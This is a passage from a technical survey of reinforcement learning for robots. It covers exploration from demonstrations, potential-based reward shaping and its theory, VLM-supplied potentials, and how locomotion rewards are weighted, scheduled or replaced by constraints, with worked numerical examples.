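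*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) also works backwards along a demonstration. Once the policy can succeed from the demonstration's first state, a second phase trains it from other starting positions, favouring those where it succeeds only some of the time. An earlier version began this phase only after the policy had mastered every demonstration from its first state, so a single difficult one could stall training. *FlashRFCL* begins it as soon as the policy has mastered one. With a success-only reward and one demonstration per task, average success across 14 simulated tasks was close to 100% within an hour. It was only slightly lower when the demonstrations contained states but no actions. But the method resets the simulator to exact states thousands of times, so the result doesn't carry over to training on a physical robot.

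### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also help without special starting positions. A person operates the robot to complete the task a few times, and the recordings go into the training data, so the data contain successes from the first update. Many methods also train the policy to imitate the recordings before or during reinforcement learning.

A modest amount of imitation can make exploration much faster. In the second corridor, a policy that moves forward 50% of the time takes an average of 2.1 million moves to reach the door. At 60%, the average falls to about 68,000, and at 90% it falls to 72. The demonstrations therefore only have to produce a policy that succeeds often enough to learn from the reward, even if it isn't a good policy yet. Large pretrained policies have the same advantage.

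*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* combined recorded demonstrations with relabelling on the pick-and-place task, where the reward was −1 at every step the box was more than five centimetres from its target. The combined method learned the task, which relabelling alone had never done.

Using demonstrations requires someone who can do the task through the robot's controls, which may be impractical for a many-fingered hand or a very fast movement. Demonstrations also help mainly near the starting positions they cover. Choi and colleagues observe that a policy trained from few demonstrations often earns no reward from most other starting positions, so the robot faces the same exploration problem it had without demonstrations. To address this, they first add starting positions close to the demonstrated ones. And if training keeps rewarding imitation, the policy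 may stick with the demonstrator's method when a faster one exists.

### Exploring with real hardware

In a simulator, a failed attempt uses only computing time. The second corridor takes about a million attempts, and if each one ended with a real robot dropping a plug, someone would have to pick up the plug a million times. The gripper would also wear out before then, given the finger wear that Ibarz and colleagues saw. Random commands can also drive an arm into the table, its own cameras or a person. These problems are a strong reason for real-robot projects to begin with demonstrations and let a person take over during training, as Luo and colleagues did.

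A recent alternative replaces random movement with deliberate experiments. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a language model that writes and runs programs (a coding agent) controls the robot directly and revises its programs after each attempt. It trains no policy and receives no demonstrations of the movements. One task was to insert each of three steel pegs into holes with clearances of 3, 1 and 0.1 millimetres. At 1 millimetre, the agent felt for the holes, and at 0.1 millimetres it learned to insert the peg corner first and then rock it upright. It succeeded with every peg at every clearance in about two and a half hours, though at the tightest clearance it failed once with each of two pegs before succeeding.

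Random motion would almost certainly have taken far longer, so prior knowledge about pegs and holes can replace much of the exploration. But a person supervised the session and gave advice, and the agent never ran the insertion unattended. The agent also dragged the board across the table, and the operator then taped the board down. In other tasks, the robot's elbow hit a camera and a mobile robot's base hit a cabinet. These accidents happened even though the control software refused commands that broke its safety limits and an operator could stop the robot at any time. Model calls for all the experiments, simulated and real, cost more than $100,000.

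The pegs also illustrate the problem with working backwards from the goal. Once a peg was in a 0.1-millimetre hole, the robot couldn't pull it out, even with 15 newtons of force and some rocking, so random movements from the finished state would have produced no new starting positions.

### The pull towards added guidance

A success-only reward is easy to write, but each way of making it learnable needs something extra, such as a simulator that can reset to any state or a person who can demonstrate the task. Without these, the easiest fix is often to add rewards for getting closer to the goal. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues note that practitioners tend to prefer these added rewards to exploration bonuses, even though bonuses have stronger theory behind them. They suggest the likely reason is the amount of training needed to visit every state.

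Rewards that hint at progress can teach the wrong behaviour. Florensa and colleagues describe a reward for bringing the ring close to the bottom of the peg, which teaches the arm to put the ring down beside the peg. The arm never learns to lift the ring over the top, because that requires moving it away from the bottom first. Adding a distance term to their own method made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened results on the key task. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several distance-based rewards, but the arm could not solve any of their three tasks with any of them, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, because its first clumsy pushes usually moved the box the wrong way and were penalised.

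## Adding guidance without changing the task

A robot stands five steps from a door. Its designer awards 5 points for going through the door, which ends the episode, and adds 1 point for every step closer, so that the robot has something to learn from on the way. A step away from the door earns nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, walking straight to the door has a return of

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ × (1 + 5) ≈ 8.60.

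If the robot instead steps forward and back for ever, it earns a point on every other step:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.26.

Pacing earns more than reaching the door, and the best policy is to walk up to the door and pace in front of it, which earns about 11.65 points. A larger reward for reaching the door would fix this, but the designer would have to work out how large. It must exceed about 8.7 points at γ = 0.95 and about 48.7 at γ = 0.99.

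The same thing happened in an early experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

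Taking a point away for every step in the wrong direction nearly fixes the problem. A step forward followed by a step back now earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, because the penalty comes one step later and discounting shrinks it. To bring this to zero, the designer has to account for the discount.

### The potential rule

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that can't create this kind of loophole. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

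F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that, for any Φ, a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The result is the same if the episode never ends, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero, provided the potentials don't grow without limit. The robot can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for bad policies as well as optimal ones, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for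 the original.

In the door example, let Φ be minus the distance to the door, so the starting state has a potential of −5 and the door 0. Every policy then gains exactly 5:

| Behaviour | Return from the door reward | Added by the potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the door | 4.07 | 5 | 9.07 |
| Pace for ever | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first step forward earns 5 − 0.95 × 4 = 1.20, and stepping back again earns 4 − 0.95 × 5 = −0.75. After discounting, the round trip earns about 0.49. A robot that stands still for those two steps earns the same amount, at 0.25 per step before discounting. The loophole is closed even though the round trip's total is positive, because both robots are only collecting their 5 points gradually.

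Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any change without this form may make the wrong policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. With that knowledge, other changes can be safe, such as pairing the naive bonus with a prize of 9 points when γ is 0.95. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every reward change that preserves a given task's optimal policies.

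### Conditions for the guarantee

The cancellation requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, including when it ends in failure. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this condition to Grześ (2017) and also apply it to episodes cut short by a time limit.

Suppose the robot starts beside a staircase, and falling down it ends the episode. The rule sets the final state's potential to zero, so the fall earns 0 − (−5) = 5 points. This doesn't encourage falling, because the robot would otherwise get the same 5 points over time. If the designer instead leaves the final state with its usual potential, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the robot stops. With large positive potentials near the door, the robot might then wait safely beside it until time runs out, even though the designer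 wanted it to attempt the difficult doorway.

A constant penalty per step can break the same condition. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), which is 20 for a one-point penalty at γ = 0.95. In a task that never ends, the penalty doesn't change which behavior is best. In the door example it might, because from ten steps away, walking to the door would return about −4.9, while immediately falling down the stairs would return −1. The penalty is harmless when only success can end the episode.

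The potential may change during training, for instance because a network is still learning it. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds in this case. The terms in the sum still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when the robot leaves a state is the same value that was added when it arrived.

Modern algorithms store and reuse old rewards, estimate returns with a network that is still learning, and often rescale the rewards, none of which the original proof addressed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions under which the guarantee still holds under these practices. According to the review, how quickly a reward can change without destabilizing learning is still an open question.

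### Safe guidance can be useless

The theorem holds for every potential function, including bad ones. A designer who mistakenly sets Φ to the distance to the door, instead of its negative, will reward the robot for moving away from the door. Walking through the door remains the optimal policy, but the robot will probably take longer to learn it.

A sensible potential can also mislead the robot. For example, a potential equal to the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal still draws the corridor robot to the reception desk. The route round the desk still has the highest return, but the robot has to discover it. The theorem compares policies once learning is finished, and a project with an hour of robot time may never get that far.

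Ng and colleagues suggested basing a helpful potential Φ on the optimal value function V*, the best return obtainable from each state. If Φ equals V*, the average shaped reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action, so the robot can judge an action from its immediate result. Nobody knows V* before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. Klassen describes two estimates from the 1999 paper. In a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, the potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a version with four flags to collect on the way, the potential was based on the fraction of the journey remaining. A robot that had collected two flags counted as halfway, since it had completed two of the five legs and was, on average, in the middle of the third.

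### The same effect as a better first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what the added reward does to a standard learner. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) for action a in state s towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With shaping, the error that it corrects is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

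Now take a second learner that gets no shaping, but whose estimates all start higher by Φ(s). Its error is

r + γ max (Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)),

which is the same number. Given the same experiences, both learners make the same corrections, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it never affects which action looks best. Nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions depend only on such comparisons, and with any of them the two learners behave identically.

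The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience gradually overwrites. So a bad potential can do the same damage as a bad initial estimate. Wiewiora warned that a learner may take exponentially long to reach the goal for the first time if its initial estimates are too low, whereas in tasks with predictable results, estimates that are too high keep this time polynomial.

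In the door example, the potential at the start is −5, a low guess at the true value of 4.07. Suppose the robot can also stand still, its estimates start at zero, and it happens to try standing still first. It earns 0.25, which is better than the zero it expects from moving, so it stands still again. It will leave the start only through occasional random moves.

Müller and Kudenko showed how much the starting estimates matter. They gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, which is the optimal value function V*. When all the learner's estimates started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it converged quickly but took much longer to become steady. Changing the starting estimates by only 0.01 removed this delay.

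Setting the starting estimates is easy in a table and hard in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko's solution is to move the potential instead, by adding the same constant to every state that doesn't end the episode:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r₀.

Here Q₀ is the starting estimate and r₀ is the reward on an ordinary step. The shift adds b to every reward before the last, so a step with no shaping reward looks neither better nor worse than expected. For a robot that loses one point per step, with estimates that start at zero and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the shift is −20. This cancels the penalty on ordinary steps. But the final state must keep a potential of zero, so the last step earns an extra 20 points, whether the robot goes through the door or down the stairs. The optimal policy is unaffected, but early in training any ending looks attractive. Müller and Kudenko therefore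 consider the method less suitable when episodes are short or when how they end matters a great deal.

They also describe a problem that no shift can remove. When potentials vary smoothly, some small moves get a shaping reward with the wrong sign. In the 20-metre corridor, the robot makes ten decisions a second and covers 0.1 metres in each, and γ is 0.99. If Φ is minus the distance to the door in metres, a robot 15 metres away earns 0.25 for driving forward, 0.15 for standing still and 0.05 for backing away. Driving forward is best, but if the learner's value estimates start at zero, whichever action it tries first will look better than the ones it hasn't tried.

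A positive potential that rises evenly from 0 at the far end to 0.9 just before the door has the opposite fault. For the last ten metres, driving forward earns slightly less than zero. Making the potential steeper doesn't help, because it multiplies these rewards by the same factor without changing their signs. It can also do harm if the potential just before the door exceeds the reward for success. The drop to zero at the door then outweighs that reward, so when the robot first succeeds, it receives a negative reward for that step.

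### Looking less far ahead and searching fewer states

Laud and DeJong (2003) explained the benefit differently. They introduced the *reward horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead a learner has to look to tell a good action from a bad one. A robot five steps from the door has to look five steps ahead with a success-only reward, but only one step ahead when Φ is minus the distance. Laud and DeJong argued that tasks with a short reward horizon are easy to learn because the learner can concentrate on a small, critical part of the task, and that good shaping shortens the horizon artificially.

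In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta and colleagues asked how many states a learner can skip if it has a rough idea of their value. They modified an algorithm called UCBVI, which records how often each action has led to each state and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It uses these counts and bonuses to calculate a deliberately high estimate of every state's value, then acts as if the estimates were true. If a state's estimate is too high, the robot is drawn to that state, and the evidence it gathers lowers the estimate.

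Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value of each state. The guess may be wrong, but it must satisfy

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

for every state and some known factor β of at least 1. In other words, the true value is never more than β times the guess. The algorithm uses the guess in two ways:

- **Scaled bonus.** The usual bonus allows for the largest return that any episode could have. UCBVI-Shaped makes it roughly proportional to Ṽ/√N, where N is the number of times the robot has tried the action, so it spends less effort on states with a low guess.
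- **Clipped values.** Whenever a value estimate exceeds βṼ(s), the algorithm cuts it down to βṼ(s).

Clipping lets the robot ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the robot stands at a junction worth 0.8, and the guess for the first state on the right is 0.3. If β is 1.5, that state can't be worth more than 0.45, so turning right must be a mistake. The robot stops turning right after a limited number of tries, and it no longer searches any state it could reach only by turning right. The number of tries grows with the square of the largest possible estimate divided by the gap, which is the 0.35 between 0.8 and 0.45. If β is 3, the limit is 0.9, so the robot can't rule out turning right.

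Gupta and colleagues call the remaining states the effective state space. They proved that the main part of the return lost during learning grows with the square root of the number of these states, not the total number. By that bound, ruling out half of the states halves the number of attempts needed to reach a given average performance. They contrast this with earlier work by Cheng and colleagues (2021), which uses a guess at the values to shorten the horizon.

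In simulated mazes, the algorithm gained most in a double corridor, where the robot started in the middle and one whole side was irrelevant. It gained much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. The version with both changes did best, usually followed by the version with clipping alone. These experiments don't closely resemble robotics, because the mazes were small enough to store in a table and Gupta and colleagues made each guess by multiplying the true optimal value by a random factor.

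The condition on Ṽ cannot be met if a designer assigns a value of zero to a state that the robot must pass through, because no β is large enough. Clipping can then keep the robot from finding the only route to the goal. Potential-based shaping has no such condition, since even a terrible potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it does not guarantee faster learning.

### Bonus and shaping on a chain

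*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) compares exploration bonuses with shaping on a simple chain of states. The robot starts with n₁ states to its right and n₂ to its left, and moves one state at a time. Stepping off either end finishes the episode, but only the right end gives a reward.

The learner in the analysis looks one step ahead and passes value back one state per success. The bonus makes it prefer states it has visited less often. The shaping is potential-based, but the learner has to work out the potentials itself from its first successful episode. The table gives the number of single moves, not episodes, that the learner needs to learn the optimal policy. The numerical columns are for 20 states to the right and 40 to the left, as in the thesis's experiments.

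| Training reward | Formula in the thesis | Moves by that formula | Moves, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | at least 2ⁿ¹⁻¹ | at least 524,288 | about 11,700 |
| With bonus | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| With learned shaping | at least 2ⁿ¹⁻¹ | at least 524,288 | about 1,220 |
| With both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 | at most 62 |

The two exponential figures are wrong for this chain. To find the chance that a random walk reaches the right-hand end, Devidze adds up the probabilities of walks with no backward move, one backward move and so on, but counts only one walk of each kind. With 20 states to cross, there are 20 walks with exactly one backward move, and the count rises quickly as backward moves are added. The correct probability of success is (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 1), or about 67% per episode. It is this high because a backward move undoes only one step,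 as in the corridor that a randomly moving robot crossed in 420 moves.

Without a bonus or shaping, the robot takes about 1,220 moves on average to reach its first success. It spends most of the remaining 10,500 moves passing the value back along the chain, one state per success. Learned shaping removes this second stage because it identifies the right move in every state on the successful path. A bonus shortens both stages. With a bonus and shaping together, the robot needs at most one trip to each end of the chain.

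Random exploration takes exponentially many episodes only if mistakes set the agent back severely. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) uses a chain in which any wrong move ends the episode. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) calculates that a random policy succeeds in one out of 2ᴺ⁻¹ episodes on such a chain with N states. The 2018 paper also picks the correct action at random for each state. If the correct action is always the same, a neural network can generalise from a few states and suddenly solve the whole chain, which makes the task look easier than it is.

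On that kind of chain, the first success is the hard part, and shaping learned from success can't help with it. A potential written by a designer can help from the first move. In the 20-metre corridor where any backward move sends the robot to the start, random exploration took about 2.1 million moves. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a robot that repeats whichever moves earned a positive reward would need about 125. An ideal novelty-seeking explorer needs just as many, but the potential doesn't require counting visits to states.

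Devidze's experiments limited each episode to 40 moves. A random policy then succeeds in fewer than one episode in 900, so exploration matters much more than in the analysis. Combining the bonus with learned shaping did better than using either alone, with two learning algorithms. When Devidze added a small reward of 0.01 on the way to the wrong end, three methods that learn their shaping from the robot's own rewards could fail or settle for a poor policy, because such methods learn from whatever reward the robot finds first.

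### Why most robot rewards lack the guarantee

Gupta and colleagues write that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping, and that most applications rely on carefully designed rewards that may change the optimal policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* says the same of robotics, and tests both kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid. With standard shaping, the robot receives Φ itself at every step, for example a score for how closely it matches a commanded speed, while with potential-based shaping it receives a reward for improving that score. The robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based shaping, but changing the size of the shaping terms did much less harm, so they were easier to tune.

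Potential-based shaping is probably unpopular partly because it speeds up learning only slightly, and partly because many terms in a robot's reward are meant to change the optimal policy. A designer who penalises jerky motion, for example, wants a different gait from the one the robot would otherwise learn. If the penalty were potential-based, a jerky gait that was optimal before would still be optimal. The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy is useful only when the original reward already describes everything the designer wants and the added terms are purely hints, a condition that fits inserting a plug much better than walking.

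The potential-based form also tends to be awkward to use. Its rewards depend on γ, can have the wrong sign for small movements, and need special treatment when an episode ends. A plain distance reward has none of these complications, and if the robot exploits it, the designer can watch a video and change the weights. Devidze notes that potential-based shaping speeds up learning only if someone who knows the task can supply a good potential function. For tasks involving a cloth or a pile of dishes, finding such a function may be as hard as writing the reward.

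### Potentials from a vision-language model

A recent method has a VLM supply the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, start with a success-only reward and a short description of the goal. Their method then works as follows:

1. The robot explores, and the system stores camera images.
2. The VLM receives random pairs of images with the description, and judges which of the two is closer to the goal.
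3. A smaller network learns to give each image a score that agrees with these judgments.
4. The system squeezes the score into the range 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential, with zero at the end of each episode.
5. The policy trains on the shaped reward, and the system recalculates the stored rewards whenever the potential changes.

The limit of 0.9 keeps the potential below the success reward of 1, so reaching the goal always looks worthwhile.

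They tested the method on seven tasks with simulated arms, such as opening a window or a microwave, using VLMs small enough to run on one graphics card. The VLMs were often wrong, with an accuracy of about 75% on the microwave and 59% on pressing a button, where always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. On opening a door and opening a drawer, they did no better than that. One VLM chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

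Even so, learning was faster than with the success-only reward on the five tasks where the judgments were better than chance, and slightly faster on the other two. On the button task, the robot reached the best policy sooner than with a dense reward written by people. Müller and Kudenko also trained policies with the VLM-based scores added directly as a reward, without the potential rule. This helped about as much on the window and microwave tasks but hindered learning on three others. They ran each configuration only five times, so small differences between the learning curves mean little, but harm appeared only without the rule, as the theorem would predict.

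A further test on the door task replaced the VLM with judgments of fixed accuracy. An accuracy of 60% was enough to speed up learning. When most judgments were wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first than with the success-only reward, but it still learned the task, even when every judgment was wrong. These runs also eventually overtook the success-only runs, possibly because a push in any direction makes a robot explore more.

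On the button and window tasks, most of the learning happened within 200,000 steps, which would take a real arm about five and a half hours of continuous motion at ten steps a second. The simulator also computed the success reward without error by checking the object's position. On a real robot, that reward would have to come from something like a success classifier, and the guarantee would then also cover policies that exploit the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels an image a success when the gripper hides the coaster, hiding the coaster remains an optimal policy under any potential.

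## Weighting many aims in one reward for walking and manipulation

A robot rewarded only for walking forward at one metre a second can reach that speed by hopping, dragging its feet or shaking its joints violently. Designers add penalties to rule out such gaits. These penalties are meant to change the optimal policy, so potential-based shaping, which leaves it unchanged, can't supply them. The reward usually becomes a weighted sum of many terms, and the weights determine how much speed the robot should give up for a smoother or more energy-efficient gait.

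### One walking reward, term by term

*SLR* (2024), a method for training four-legged robots, uses a fairly typical reward. The robot receives a commanded velocity and turning rate, and at every step its reward is the weighted sum of terms like these:

| Aim | Quantity | Weight | What the term prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | exp(−‖v_cmd − v‖²/0.25), horizontal velocity | 1.0 | Ignoring the commanded velocity |
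| Tracking | exp(−(ω_cmd − ω)²/0.25), turning rate | 0.5 | Drifting off course |
| Posture | Vertical velocity, squared | −2.0 | Bouncing |
| Posture | Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | Rocking |
| Posture | Error in body height, squared | −10 | Crouching |
| Posture | Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 | Leaning |
| Effort | Mechanical power of the joints | −0.00002 | Wasting energy |
| Smoothness | Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | Jerky movement |
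| Smoothness | Change in action since the last step, squared | −0.01 | Sudden commands to the motors |
| Feet | Error in foot height, squared, times the foot's horizontal speed | −0.01 | Dragging the feet |

The foot term gives no penalty while a foot is planted, because the foot's speed is then zero. The power term doesn't penalise holding a deep crouch, which strains the robot's motors without moving its joints, so *SLR* also penalises squared torque. The robot maker Menlo gives torque a weight of −0.0002 in *reinforcement learning reward design*.

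A term's weight is a poor guide to how much the term matters. A body height error of three centimetres reduces the reward by 10 × 0.03² = 0.009. If each of the twelve joints accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, the acceleration term reduces it by 0.12, over ten times as much, although its weight is 40 million times smaller.

Some penalties mainly help a simulated gait work on real motors. *SayTap* (2023) labels its penalties on action changes, rocking and bouncing "sim-to-real" for this reason. It switches off the rocking and bouncing penalties for a bounding gait, which requires both movements. Rewards for two-legged robots often include a term for the time each foot spends in the air, which *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) and Menlo use to discourage shuffling.

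### Choosing the weights

Designers mostly tune the weights by training a policy, watching it, changing a weight and training again. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, write that this "often takes several months". They log a small example that began by rewarding a simulated four-legged robot only for speed and low torque. The robot bumped its body and legs on the ground, slipped, and did not trot.

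Body contact stopped only after its penalty weight was raised from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. For slipping, a weight of 100 was too low and 10,000 cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so the weight was set to 1,000. Adding a term for trotting then fixed the gait but made the feet slip slightly more. The process took nine rounds of training.

Tuned weights also transfer poorly. Kim and colleagues tuned a twelve-term reward for one robot and applied it to another that was twice as heavy, adjusting only the torque weight for the difference in mass. The second robot followed commands much less accurately, and its joints strayed far from their normal positions because the penalty for this was now too small relative to the other terms. Published weights vary widely. The weight of the penalty on action changes is 0.005 in Genesis World's *Training a locomotion policy with RL*, 0.1 in NVIDIA's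 *Configuration Guide* and 1.0 in Menlo's table. The robots, tasks and action units differ, so a designer can't just copy a weight from one setup to another.

Using fewer reward terms makes tuning easier. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) observe that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but they use fewer than ten. Two models of humanoid robot walked in the real world using their policies.

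### How a penalty can stop a robot from walking

Suppose a walking robot is commanded to move at one metre per second, the tracking reward is exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25), where v is its speed, and moving its legs incurs an effort penalty of 0.05 per step.

| Behaviour | Tracking | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Clumsy gait at 0.1 m/s | 0.039 | −0.05 | −0.011 |
| Better gait at 0.2 m/s | 0.077 | −0.05 | 0.027 |
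| Good gait at 1 m/s | 1.000 | −0.05 | 0.950 |

Walking at full speed is by far the best policy, but walking beats standing still only above about 0.18 metres a second. A robot that improves in small steps will probably try something like the clumsy gait first, and training then pushes it back towards standing still. If the clumsy gait also risks a fall that ends the episode, standing still has an even greater advantage over it.

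The tracking reward contributes to the problem because it is nearly flat when the robot is far from the commanded speed. Going from standing still to 0.1 metres a second adds only 0.021 to the reward. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot with an arm, uses a narrower curve that divides the squared error by 0.0625. With that curve, standing still would earn about one ten-millionth, and even a tiny penalty could outweigh the gain from starting to move.

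A quadratic reward, −(v − 1)², is steep far from the target speed of 1 metre a second. Speeding up from rest to 0.1 metres a second adds 0.19, which easily outweighs the penalty for effort. However, the quadratic is flatter near the target. When Kim and colleagues replaced their quadratic reward with an exponential one and retuned the weights, the tracking error fell from 0.498 to 0.367, though the robot used more torque. A quadratic reward is also never positive, so a robot may gain by falling over early if a fall ends the episode.

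Training can also begin with slower commands. At a commanded speed of 0.3 metres a second, the exponential reward is 0.70 for standing still and 0.85 for moving at 0.1 metres a second, so the clumsy gait has a higher total reward than standing still, even after its effort penalty. *TransCurriculum* (2026) starts with commands between −1 and 1 metre a second and widens the range as the policy improves. It reports that starting with a range of −5 to 5 destabilises learning.

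The learning algorithm can cause similar failures. SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, had done worse than the standard method, PPO, in large walking simulations, and some projects had changed the reward to make it work. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) instead started exploration with small movements around the robot's normal pose, corrected how the algorithm handled time limits, and passed rewards back over several steps at once. SAC then matched PPO on seven robots with the rewards designed for PPO, so its earlier poor performance was at least partly due to exploration rather than the rewards.

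### Introducing penalties gradually

The most direct remedy is to leave out the effort penalty until the robot can walk. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* on 15 simulated control tasks with a penalty for large actions. When the penalty had a high weight, the standard algorithm often learned only to make small actions. For example, it never learned to make a simulated cheetah run.

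Their method trains on the task reward alone until the policy has settled, then switches to the full reward. It stores both rewards for every step, so it can still use the old experience after the switch. The method helped most on tasks that the robot could learn without the penalty but not with it. It made little difference where small actions already suited the task, as in balancing a pole, or where the robot couldn't learn the task at all.

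*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) raised the penalties gradually, including on four simulated manipulation tasks that penalised jerk, effort and abrupt actions. When penalties made up a quarter of the reward's weight, this raised average success from 62.1% to 97.6%. When they made up three quarters, success was close to zero with or without the gradual increase. At that weight, the full reward may favour doing very little, in which case no schedule can help.

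The two papers differ somewhat on why the method works. In the 2024 experiments, resetting the networks at the switch caused a lasting drop in performance, which suggests that the benefit comes from a policy that can already do the task. In the 2026 experiments, performance soon recovered after a reset. These tests covered only a few simulated tasks. Both papers cite a three-stage version for autonomous trucks that brought little benefit.

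Gradual penalties are still common. Seo and colleagues raise theirs as episodes get longer, which happens as the robot learns to stay upright. *GeCCo* (2025) starts its penalties at zero and raises them with the difficulty of the terrain. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) continuously adjusts the relative weight of the penalties, raising it when the robot nears a safety limit and lowering it when the robot is well within the limit. With this method, a real four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling.

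### Multiplying terms or imitating a motion

If the designer multiplies the tracking reward by an effort score between 0 and 1, the penalty for effort shrinks when the tracking reward is small. With an effort score of 0.95, the clumsy gait gets a reward of 0.039 × 0.95 = 0.037, about twice the reward for standing still. Its reward would still be higher than for standing still with any effort score above 0.47.

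Multiplication also stops the robot from making up for one very bad score with several good ones. *RL + Model-based Control* (2023) multiplies scores for smooth actions, feet that don't slip and a level body, so a robot that slips badly loses nearly all of this part of its reward. The drawback is that early in training, when the robot tends to score badly on everything, improving one score adds little reward. Three scores of 0.1 multiply to 0.001, and raising one to 0.2 adds only another 0.001.

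A designer can also reward the robot for copying a reference motion, such as a recording of a person's movement adapted to the robot's body. Standing still then scores badly on every joint that should be moving, and lifting a leg at the right moment earns reward immediately, even before the robot has travelled any distance. The reference also sets much of the style that would otherwise require posture and foot terms. NVIDIA's guide uses seven tracking terms for the body's position and motion, and only five penalties.

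Seo and colleagues used this approach to train a real humanoid to perform a dance lasting over two minutes. But copying requires a suitable reference, and Kim and colleagues point out that it limits the robot to the kinds of motion in the available data. *RL + Model-based Control* needs no recordings because it computes reference motions as needed with an optimal controller.

### Constraints in place of penalties

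With a constraint, the designer sets a limit instead of a weight. Kim and colleagues kept three reward terms, for tracking, torque and smoothness, and turned the other aims into eleven constraints. Some limit how often an event may happen. For example, body contact may occur in no more than 2.5% of steps. Others limit an average, such as limiting average foot speed to 0.2 metres a second while the foot is on the ground. These limits have physical units, and some come from the robot's specifications.

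Their algorithm adds a term to the training objective that falls steeply as the policy approaches a limit and has almost no effect when the policy is well within it. An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, so the algorithm starts with looser ones and tightens them as the policy improves.

In the small example that took nine rounds with penalties, three constraints fixed the same three faults in three rounds, and the final speed reward was slightly higher (0.92 versus 0.87). This was one example, run by people who favoured constraints, so the ratio of nine to three is only suggestive. Better evidence comes from seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, which all learned to walk with the same reward weights except the one for torque. The designers still had to adjust some limits for body size and shape. Two of the policies also worked on real robots.

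Constraints can stop exploration just as penalties can. *CaT* (2024) found that learning failed completely when it enforced constraints too strictly from the start. Another method it tested ended the episode at any violation, so an untrained robot, which always violated something, had no chance to learn. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani note that aims such as saving energy have no natural limit, so they suit a weighted reward term better than a constraint.

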